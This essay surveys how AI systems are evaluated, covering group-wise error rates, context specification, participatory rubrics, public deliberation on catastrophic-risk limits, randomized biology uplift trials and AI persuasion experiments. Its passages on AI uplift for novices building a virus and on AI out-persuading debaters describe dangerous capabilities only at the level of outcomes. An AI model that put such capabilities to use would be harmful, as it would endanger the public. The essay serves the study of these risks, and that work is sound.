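The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group. A well-known example is *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs of their faces. It showed that accuracy varied with skin color and gender. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) goes further by scoring language models' advice for particular user profiles. It compares a score from a judge who sees only the answer with a score that accounts for the user's circumstances, since the same advice may suit one person and endanger another.

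Measuring error rates by group requires enough people in each group. If the evaluator draws 200 claimants at random, she can expect only about ten with limited English, and there is roughly a 9% chance that all ten get correct answers (0.79^10). If she instead recruited 250 from each group, her raw error rate would be about 11%, and she would have to weight the groups by their real shares to estimate the whole office's rate, 2%.

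An evaluator also has to choose which groups to compare before she can find a difference between them. If claimants with limited English are equally common at every age, and she divides claimants by age, she will find a 2% error rate in every group and may conclude that the chatbot treats everyone alike. The office probably doesn't record how well people write English. She could use country of birth instead, but that would put fluent immigrants in the wrong group and miss native speakers who struggle to write.

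Evaluators often choose which social groups to study by following earlier tests. Rauh and colleagues found that 23% of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity measured bias by associating occupations with men or women. They trace this partly to two benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, which were built to test how well language models work out which person a pronoun refers to. Other researchers reused them as general tests of social bias, and some applied the same approach to image generators. Few evaluations covered disability, age, religion, nationality or social class.

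More groups aren't always better, however. Rauh and colleagues warn that recording sensitive traits can expose people to danger or invade their privacy, and that fixed categories fit badly with things like ethnicity and gender identity. Some communities may not want evaluators to count them at all. An undocumented relative of a claimant could reasonably prefer a less accurate chatbot to a database of who has trouble with English. (Who should make such choices is a separate question.)

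### From a worry to something observable

Evaluators can't learn from groups and error rates alone which problems matter in a particular workplace. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a process called context specification to identify those problems before anyone chooses a test. Evaluators interview people, run workshops and read internal documents. They turn vague worries into named constructs, then write down how the system might lead to each outcome and what would count as evidence of it.

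Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for operations controller jobs. Recruiters can also ask a chatbot about the candidates. Staff worry, among other things, that the tool will create extra work and that frontline workers will be blamed for its mistakes. The evaluators classify these worries under "productivity" and "accountability".

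The most useful part is what Holmes and colleagues call a linking mechanism, an account of how the system's behavior could produce an outcome through what people do with it. For instance, recruiters short of time may accept the top-ranked names, or a chatbot's summary may influence how they read an application. The ranking might also favor applicants with the wrong skills, since a controller needs to be good at handling disruption. To check, evaluators have to find out how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether they read the summary or the application first, which no benchmark of the ranking model could measure.

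The result is a "context brief", which also sorts questions by where evaluators can answer them. Testers could measure from their desks how often the benefits office's chatbot misstates a rule, but someone would have to follow the claims to learn whether claimants act on the mistake.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, describes a six-stage procedure that begins with specifying the context. It applies every stage to one worry, that teachers and pupils will rely too heavily on a classroom chatbot.

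| Stage | What evaluators do | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people in the setting what matters to them | School leaders, teachers and the community raise over-reliance |
| Identify | Design tests that would make it visible | Plan to record when teachers let the chatbot decide |
| Represent | Run trials with a large and varied group | Enroll teachers with different seniority and experience of AI |
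| Compare | Score the results against the original worry | Check how often teachers review the quizzes it writes |
| Learn | Discuss the findings with the people concerned | Teachers decide what to change |
| Extend | Keep monitoring after the trial | Follow reliance and learning as classrooms change |

Schwartz and colleagues would also recruit people who don't use AI, because a system can affect them anyway, and give their responses extra weight so that enthusiasts don't dominate the results. Participants would give informed consent and learn about the system's known faults before they start. If a harm is too dangerous to provoke, evaluators would use a safer proxy scenario that resembles the real one in the ways that matter. Automated tests of the same constructs could run alongside the trials.

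In the field, unlike in a desk test, the effects of other changes can be mistaken for the effects of the system. If the number of wrong claims falls after the office installs a new chatbot, the cause may be the two caseworkers hired that month. CIRCLE addresses this with comparison groups and a record of every departure from the plan, but a busy office may find it hard to keep some claimants on the old system for long enough.

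Neither paper reports a field trial. Holmes and colleagues say that their rail operator is hypothetical, and the school in *CIRCLE* is a vignette. The papers also aren't independent, since Holmes and both co-authors worked on *CIRCLE*. They make a reasonable case that the procedure could find harms a benchmark misses, but they don't show that it has done so or what it would cost. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated testing and may be beyond many teams working alone.

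The rail example also shows how easily evaluators can leave people out. Holmes and colleagues think the process should include anyone the choice of criteria could disadvantage, and they list job candidates as an affected group. The evaluators in the example interview recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders, but no candidates. The method even lets evaluators use a language model in place of the people concerned when those people are hard to reach, although Holmes and colleagues caution that evaluators usually have to learn about informal matters, such as workarounds and time pressure, from people directly.

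### Is safety a property of a model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether an output is dangerous often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email can look just like an ordinary work email that asks a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never given. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by also stopping it from writing many normal ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

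The phishing argument challenges safety evaluators directly, because phishing is one of the harms they test for. But it doesn't refute the case for capability tests. METR, for example, treats a dangerous capability only as an early warning, and Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red-teaming for a similar purpose. The argument is also weaker when the output itself is dangerous, as with detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, which are a hazard regardless of who asks for them or why.

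A safety researcher could still object that there are too many contexts to test. Thirty kinds of public service, twenty languages and ten groups of users already make 6,000 combinations for a single model, and the developer may replace the model before anyone has studied a hundred of them.

Rauh and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with high-risk uses and map the steps a typical user would take, then monitor what happens after release. Organizations can also divide the work. Google DeepMind (2023) assigned the capability layer mainly to model developers, human interaction mainly to the companies that build applications, and systemic impact mainly to third parties. Evaluators can at least be open about the gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out.

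These are sensible ways to divide the work, but they shift much of it to organizations like the benefits office, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many of these have poor records and no evaluators. Safety testers also have to be selective, choosing a few threat models out of many, so they have little basis for dismissing contextual evaluation as selective.

The objection about irreversible harm is harder to answer, because nobody should release a model to find out whether it helps someone start a pandemic. Weidinger and Raji's group reply that measuring real-world performance doesn't mean waiting for people to get hurt. Drug companies test in stages before they treat vulnerable patients, and aircraft makers run simulations before anyone flies. Monitoring then catches what the early tests missed. For example, reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation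 after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities adjusted their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

The reply works well for bad benefits advice, where the office could try the chatbot with volunteers and correct it after the first complaints. Regulators could likewise learn from the vaccine reports because they could change the advice before most people were affected. The reply doesn't work for a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. Evaluators would have to rely on a safe proxy, such as testing whether the model helps people with a harmless stage of the work, which is close to what safety evaluators already do.

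Some safety researchers agree that assessments need to consider context. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends that safety assessments cover how a system interacts with the rest of the world, including social, economic and political structures. It draws on the same engineering tradition as the three-layer framework.

The remaining objection is that a model keeps its abilities in every context, so the developer can learn something about all of them from one good capability test. The EU AI Act similarly classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The evaluation group Apollo Research (2024) quotes this rule but complained that nobody had yet specified which capabilities those were.

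Ethics researchers can accept much of this. Weidinger and colleagues included capability as a layer of their framework and called evaluating it critical but insufficient. Ethics researchers can also point out that what a model can do may change after it leaves the developer. A benefits office could add its own tools, and better tools made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at hacking. But this makes the safety researcher's worry worse, since the developer's test may have missed the ability that matters. Someone who steals the model's weights wouldn't be constrained by the office's instructions, filters or caseworkers. Evaluators can't interview the thief or watch him work, so a test of what the model can do is some of the best evidence available about what he might do with it.

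## Who should define what is measured?

Before anyone can count the benefits chatbot's bad answers, someone has to decide what a bad answer is. A benefits lawyer and a claimant would define it differently. In AI research, the people who build a test often also define what it measures, sometimes without realizing it.

### From a broad idea to a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that people disagree about, such as democracy and media bias. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. The paper's main example is measuring the amount of text an AI system produces that demeans social groups.

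The top level is the *background concept*, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. That is too broad to measure, so evaluators narrow it into a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition of what they will measure. They might limit it to text about women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then borrow a definition from earlier research that covers text with dehumanizing or offensive associations and text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Careful readers could still disagree about whether a sentence fits that definition, so the evaluators search social psychology and linguistics for patterns they can observe, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They give each pattern an indicator, a variable for how often it occurs, and add up the indicators to get the score. An answer that compares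 older people to furniture twice and to a disease once would score 3.

The next level is the *measurement instruments*, such as annotation guidelines, scoring rules and software. The evaluators have to choose who does the counting. Sociolinguists are good at recognizing the patterns, members of the three groups may notice things that outsiders don't, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably cheapest but need more training. When the annotators apply the guidelines to a sample of the system's answers, they produce the last level, the *measurements*.

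Evaluators then have to ask whether the numbers measure what they were meant to measure. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs, and disabled people might add that it also omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Both faults are in the definition, and more careful counting wouldn't reveal either. But if a software bug leaves one pattern out of the sum, the fault is in the instrument, and a programmer can fix it without knowing anything about disability.

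A companion paper, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), proposes stating any such task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The benefits office might measure the share (amount) of misleading statements (concept) in the chatbot's replies (instances) to claimants with limited English (population). People could dispute each of these four choices.

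### Why write the definition down first?

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group counts as one. If their decisions differed, the score mixes several unwritten definitions.

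People without technical training can hardly argue with a definition that exists only in scoring code and test items. A claimant is unlikely to read the code, but she can read the sentence "an answer is bad if it misstates the rules" and reply that a correct answer can still mislead someone who takes "separated" to mean "living in different places". She can argue that the office should count such answers without knowing how it would do so. The main reason Wallach and colleagues give for separating the two steps is that policymakers, users and members of marginalized groups can then join the debate about what to measure and leave specialists to work out how to measure it.

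In practice the two steps overlap, because evaluators often revise a definition when they find out how much work it takes to apply. Suppose the claimants win their argument, and the office then learns that it would have to interview people to find out which answers misled them. Somebody will propose going back to the lawyer's definition, and the claimants may no longer be there to object.

### The case for experts

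Safety evaluators have good reasons to write their own definitions. Defining dangerous hacking ability requires knowing where an attacker would get stuck without help. Members of the public might worry about a model that can explain what ransomware is, although that information is in any encyclopedia, and overlook one that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's file server.

The two examples also differ in whether people's views affect the answer. Whether a sentence demeans disabled people depends partly on how they take it, so their views are evidence. Code that can break into a server can do so whatever anyone thinks of it, and attackers will use any method that works, including those that a public definition left out.

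Citizens' assemblies bring ordinary people together to deliberate over an extended period and make recommendations. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialist knowledge. Giving an assembly the necessary details could also create an information hazard, meaning that the information might help someone do harm.

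The same problem affects definitions. A fully systematized concept lists observable signs. If the concept is help with biological weapons, that list could serve as a guide to the steps where weapon makers get stuck. Evaluators could publish a more general version, but then the public would be debating a different definition from the one evaluators use.

Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Those who knew these concepts least were also the least worried about catastrophe. This doesn't show that learning the concepts would change their minds, since people who already worry may be more likely to study them. But a panel from a machine learning conference would probably define the danger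 differently from a panel from safety organizations, so whoever chooses the panel would influence the definition.

### The values in an expert's definition

Nobody can work out how much risk to accept just from knowing how attacks work. METR's limit, a chance of catastrophe below 1% over a developer's lifetime, was only an illustration, and expertise in computer security can't show that 1% is a better limit than 0.01%. The people who would bear the risk include many who will never use the model or profit from it.

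Experts also have to decide what counts as severe. Suppose a developer counts a cyberattack as severe if it causes $1 billion in damage. An attack that closed a stock exchange for a day might qualify. An attack that closed every clinic in a poor region for a month might kill far more people but not qualify, because it caused only $20 million in damage. The developer could count deaths instead, but it would have to decide whether to include patients who died later because a hospital postponed their operations. A count of deaths might also exclude a fraud that emptied the accounts of five million poor families. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they have no special authority on which should matter.

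At least one developer appears to have made such choices without consulting anyone outside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' safety policies, gave one framework 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators about acceptable risk. The framework also got 0% for justifying any departure from the risk levels that other industries accept, but 50% for defining its thresholds. A score of 0% means that the reviewers found no evidence, so the developer may still have consulted outsiders privately.

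### Canes, drums and snake boats

Participatory methods are rare in safety research, so their most detailed recent trials come from work on other harms. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to help define what makes a picture of each of six objects "culturally appropriate". Ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing notes. Eight people from Kerala, in south India, discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat. Nine people from neighboring Tamil Nadu discussed the Mridangam, a drum, and Pallanguzhi, a board game.

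In hour-long online workshops, participants considered AI-generated images and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these comments into yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image must meet every one to pass.

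For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is of little use to a blind person. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. Its criteria for the saree, however, largely matched those from the workshops.

Participants also made choices that more knowledge couldn't have settled. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary QWERTY one, so a picture of either is accurate, and an evaluator working from a manufacturer's catalog would have accepted both. The blind participants preferred the braille keyboard, which emphasizes tactile culture and fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

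Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. One researcher and GPT-4o each checked the images against the rubric.

| Object | Images the researcher passed | Images GPT-4o passed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% |
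| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% |

The agreement rates are fairly high mostly because so many images were obviously bad. GPT-4o recognized 65% of the good notetaker images and rejected 83% of the bad ones. Since only 8% were good, about three-quarters of the notetaker images it passed should have failed. All the snake boat images it passed should also have failed. It judged the color of a cane almost perfectly but agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid. Many of the criteria it judged badly were highly important to participants. If evaluators drop those criteria because a machine can't score them, participants will have less say in what is measured than the workshops suggest.

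The evidence that the rubrics capture participants' views is encouraging but weak. A researcher who applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop images matched the majority view on more than 80% of the images, but the researchers had written the rubrics from discussions of those same images.

### One person's ratings for a whole community

A related study also led from Microsoft Research, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), gave communities more control over the definition. The researchers worked with three disability organizations, one each for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the US. Each organization had collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen and had sorted them under its own themes, such as education and employment. The researchers used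 these photographs as the definition instead of a checklist.

The researchers used the descriptions of the photographs to generate new images, and a lead from each organization gave each image a single overall rating from 1 to 5. The researchers had considered asking the leads to compare images in pairs or to rate several qualities separately, but the leads found both difficult. In a pair, they couldn't consistently say whether an image that infantilized a disabled person was better or worse than one that erased the disability. With separate ratings, they couldn't judge how well an image represented people apart from how well the AI had drawn it. The researchers then trained an AI model for each organization, called a "Community Scorer," to predict its lead's ratings.

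The lead of the Kenyan blind organization wanted images to show learners with their hands correctly on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates. Such an image could earn a high rating even if the device looked slightly wrong, whereas a single faulty feature would fail it under the rubric for the braille notetaker. One study was about objects and the other about people, but a researcher who assumed that blind people mainly want accurate equipment would have missed what this lead cared about most.

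To test the scorers, the researchers compared each scorer's ranking of new images with the lead's. They reported correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. If there were no ties, this means the scorers put 61%, 68% and 75% of pairs of images in the same order as the leads did, where chance would give 50%. The best off-the-shelf measure agreed with the leads on about 58%, 60% and 67% of pairs. The scorers' advantage over that measure wasn't statistically significant after correction for three comparisons, though they clearly beat the same AI model without the training. The scorers were more useful as filters. They let through between 20% and 50% of the images the leads had rated badly, while the untrained model let through nearly all of them.

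When one of the leads rated some images again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the first. The researchers had also removed the most offensive images beforehand to spare the leads, so nobody knows whether the scorers would catch the worst ones.

### What counts as talking about math

In the third study, participants joined after the definition was finished. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that labels what pupils say in math lessons. Six current and former educators had labeled five transcripts by hand, and the researchers chose and adjusted the system by comparing its labels with the educators'. One researcher then showed four eighth-graders from a multilingual classroom the labels on their own conversations and asked whether they agreed.

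They mostly did. But one girl, Ximena, objected when the system labeled her remark "Math pisses me off" as off-task. She had said it while working on a problem, and she argued that she was talking about math, "but not in a good way". A boy, Diego, had said that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", and the system labeled this as a claim and a disagreement. He said he was only guessing, and asked, "There's no guess?" The codebook, which defines the labels, had no category for guesses.

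Some of the pupils' objections were about ordinary errors. The system also mistook two pupils' counting aloud for a claim, which better instructions might fix. But matching the educators' labels more closely could not have shown that a category was missing, because the educators were using the same codebook.

The pupils aren't automatically right about their own talk. A teacher measuring how much of the lesson went into solving the problem might still call Ximena's complaint off-task, while a teacher measuring engagement might not. Her objection showed that "off-task" could mean two different things, and someone still has to decide which meaning the school needs.

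In all three studies, researchers chose the topic and named the construct. The workshop participants and the disability organizations decided what the construct meant. The pupils were meant to judge the system's output but ended up disputing the construct. Checking the labels couldn't answer the larger question of whether anyone should record pupils' conversations and have a machine classify them.

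### Who speaks, who pays and who decides

Participation also raises the question of who can speak for a community. Johnson and colleagues recruited eight people through their own networks and do not claim that this group can speak for Kerala. The Kenyan blind people's organization represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. Its lead consulted some of them over three months, through a workshop with 16 people and visits that involved more than 50. This gives the lead a much stronger claim to speak for the learners than a stranger would have, although it rests on conversations with around 2% of them. An advocacy organization may also prefer images of success, and members whose lives look different might not recognize themselves in those images.

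Members of a group also disagree. In the workshops on cultural objects, participants disagreed on a third of the images. The researchers left out contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, and acknowledge that this can reproduce the dominant view. It can also leave the decision to the developer. Suppose most claimants find the chatbot's fraud warnings frightening, but those the office has investigated want them kept. If the evaluators drop the subject, whoever writes the chatbot's instructions will decide whether the warnings stay. Johnson and colleagues suggest further deliberation, or measures that allow more than one right answer. The office could report two scores, much as it would report error rates by group.

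The work required is another obstacle. A general image model can depict thousands of communities, and Johnson and colleagues concede that their method can't cover them all. They suggest showing people a rubric that an AI model has drafted, and keeping the longer workshops for cases where the draft is badly wrong. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tested AI help with drafting definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and found that it made the work more feasible but had limits. As the braille notetaker example shows, a draft is likely to be worst for the people the model knows least about, and an evaluator from outside the group may not notice. Members of the group should at least see every draft.

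Taking part also takes time, and not everyone pays participants for it. Johnson and colleagues paid £75 to participants in the UK and 500 rupees, then worth less than £5, to those in India. The disability organizations' contracts included financial support. But developers can reuse a rubric or a set of ratings on every later model after the participants' pay has stopped.

The most serious criticism is that organizations can consult people and then ignore them. Johnson and colleagues call their own workshops consultation because the participants had no power over what happened to the results. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 AI projects that document some way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions. People most often took part in problem framing, evaluation or governance, and less often in building or training the model. Many of the records lacked independent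 confirmation, so it is hard to tell real influence from what critics call "participation-washing".

As a remedy, Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a record that software can read and outsiders can audit. In the benefits office, a claimant might report that the chatbot misread "go away for work". The ledger would record her report, along with what she consented to, what the office paid her and how it may reuse her words. The office would turn the report into a test, run it before and after fixing the chatbot, and link both results to her entry. It would then repeat the test at every update to catch the fault if it returned. If the test keeps catching faults, "participation credits" keep the claimant's contribution on record and can support further payment. "Capability vouchers" let an authorized representative of the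 claimants demand a restriction or pause a function.

The ledger would make it much easier to show that an office had ignored someone. It wouldn't by itself give claimants any power, because a voucher binds only an organization that has agreed to honor it. Credits might also tempt people to submit tests for the money, and Mushkani warns of gaming and coercion. Mushkani drew the ledger's requirements from documents on four urban projects and checked that the records fit the proposed format, but hasn't yet tried it in a working system.

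### Could the public set the limit on catastrophic risk?

If experts know how attacks work but have no special authority over how much risk is tolerable, the obvious compromise is to divide the work between them and the public. Xiyue proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how much risk society should bear and what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether institutions kept within those limits. Experts would do the technical diagnosis. For AI evaluations, this would mean the public sets the acceptable level of risk and experts build the tests that show whether a model exceeds it.

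There seems to be no published case in which members of the public set such a limit and a developer had to follow it. Several exercises use similar methods but cover other subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado deliberated about AI regulation, and the organizers compared their views with those of control groups. The subject was a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, which is closer to decisions in a benefits office than to the risk of a pandemic. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes a plan for a US assembly that would hear from expert witnesses and then recommend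 a type of AI risk framework to the government. Its topics include biometrics and health care, and it would produce a public report that the government could ignore.

Other researchers have asked the public about catastrophe, but not about acceptable risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard on how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was and how much priority to give to preventing it. Their answers don't show how much risk they would accept, because someone could think a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and that even 0.001% would be too high. A quick poll about acceptable risk might not be very useful either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth, both of which would distort an answer given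 in a minute.

AI companies have run their own consultations. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for trying, but notes that the companies set the agenda, aren't bound by the results, and have relied on online formats and narrow samples, sometimes excluding people who know little about AI. Avoiding all of these limits while moving quickly is hard. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favors in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but proposes a global consultation held mainly online, on the grounds that there may not be time for anything else.

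Even a risk limit set by a well-run assembly with real power wouldn't settle much by itself. Suppose the assembly decides that releasing a model may add at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Two experts study the test results, and one estimates the added risk at 0.01% while the other estimates it at 0.5%. The ordinary average of their estimates is 0.255%, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer for estimates this far apart, is about 0.07%, which is under it. Whether the company can release the model therefore depends on which average is used.

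An assembly would therefore have to set rules for weighing evidence as well as a number. It could decide in advance how to combine conflicting estimates and who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear, neither of which requires technical expertise. It would also need a way to check that experts had followed its rules. That would be difficult with a report like METR's on Anthropic, where the company redacted most of the key evidence. An assembly could send a few members, or specialists it trusts, to read the full version in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust their account of it.

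## Can studies of real people and real use satisfy both sides?

With both the criminal who wants to get into the hospital's network and the claimant who has to repay a year of benefits, the harm depends on what a person does with an AI system's answers. Evaluators in both communities therefore have a reason to study people as well as models, and in 2026 researchers published several large studies that do so.

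### Trials of what people can do with AI

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can measure it the way drug companies test medicines. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task, but one group gets the AI system and the other gets ordinary tools such as a search engine. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

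Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this design to study whether AI helps beginners learn the laboratory skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells and that isn't known to cause disease. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Staff told participants what to produce but not how, and left them to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples didn't know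 which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

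Their other results lean toward a modest benefit. In the AI group 68.8% completed the cell task, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a slight disadvantage and more than a doubling, and an analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves less weight than one registered in advance. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a tenfold benefit implausible for those models and beginners.

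The trial also revealed problems that a biology benchmark would have missed. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a beginner would have trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, which removed one obstacle an attacker might face. But companies have released several generations of models since the trial. A trained biologist might also recognize a wrong sequence and get more useful help from the same model. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI could help more or less than it did at the bench.

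A randomized trial measures an average effect, so it is an odd fit for a safety evaluator concerned with the worst case. Each volunteer is in only one group, so nobody can know how she would have done in the other. Suppose AI enables one beginner in fifty to make a virus and does nothing for the other 49. The safety evaluator is worried about that one beginner, but in a group of 77 the effect would be one or two extra successes, which Hong and colleagues couldn't have distinguished from luck.

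### How much uplift is too much?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to routinely measure "harmful capability uplift". They would add a third condition to the trial, in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and AI achieved something together or the people only passed on the model's answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues mainly measure uplift with a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. For the core tasks in Hong's trial, U is 5.2 / 6.6, or about 0.79. They suggest that researchers decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as U = 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the model is safe, so researchers should then run an equivalence test,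 which checks whether the data rule out an effect as large as the one they fear. Few participants in Hong's trial succeeded, but the 95% interval for its main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift.

A ratio has weaknesses as a safety measure. A rise from 10% to 50% gives the same ratio as a rise from one in a million to five in a million. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would flag that result for the highest level of scrutiny. But if 2% of beginners can do a task unaided, a comparison group of 76 will contain no successes about 22% of the time (0.98^76), and a single success in the AI group would then raise the flag by chance.

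Vaccaro and colleagues also list nine earlier public evaluations, mostly by AI companies. Four of the nine evaluations don't report how many people took part. In one, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without it. Hong's participants had models from the same series, but the estimated benefit in the lab was much smaller. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about inferring practical ability from written plans.

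*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol. It concludes that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators don't currently need a single go/no-go answer. This approach is close to how an ethics researcher would study caseworkers. It is less useful to a developer that has to make a go/no-go decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

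A benefits office could use the same design by assigning claimants at random to the chatbot or the telephone line and counting how many submit a correct claim. This would settle whether the chatbot helps those claimants more than the telephone does, but the result would depend on some contestable choices. The chatbot would probably look better against a leaflet than against an experienced caseworker. If the office recruited through its website, it would miss people who struggle to use one. If it counted only submitted claims, it would leave out anyone who gave up.

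An uplift trial can settle an argument about whether to test models or people, because it tests both. It leaves open whether to recruit likely attackers or likely victims, and who chooses the outcome to measure. In Hong's trial, the funders and experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, but participants had no part in it. Leaving participants out of the design is easier to defend when the outcome is a working virus than when it is a good answer about benefits.

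### Can AI out-persuade a debating champion?

Unlike uplift trials, where the AI's user might do harm, persuasion experiments study people whom the AI might harm. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. For most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal for the UK from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

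The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
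| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

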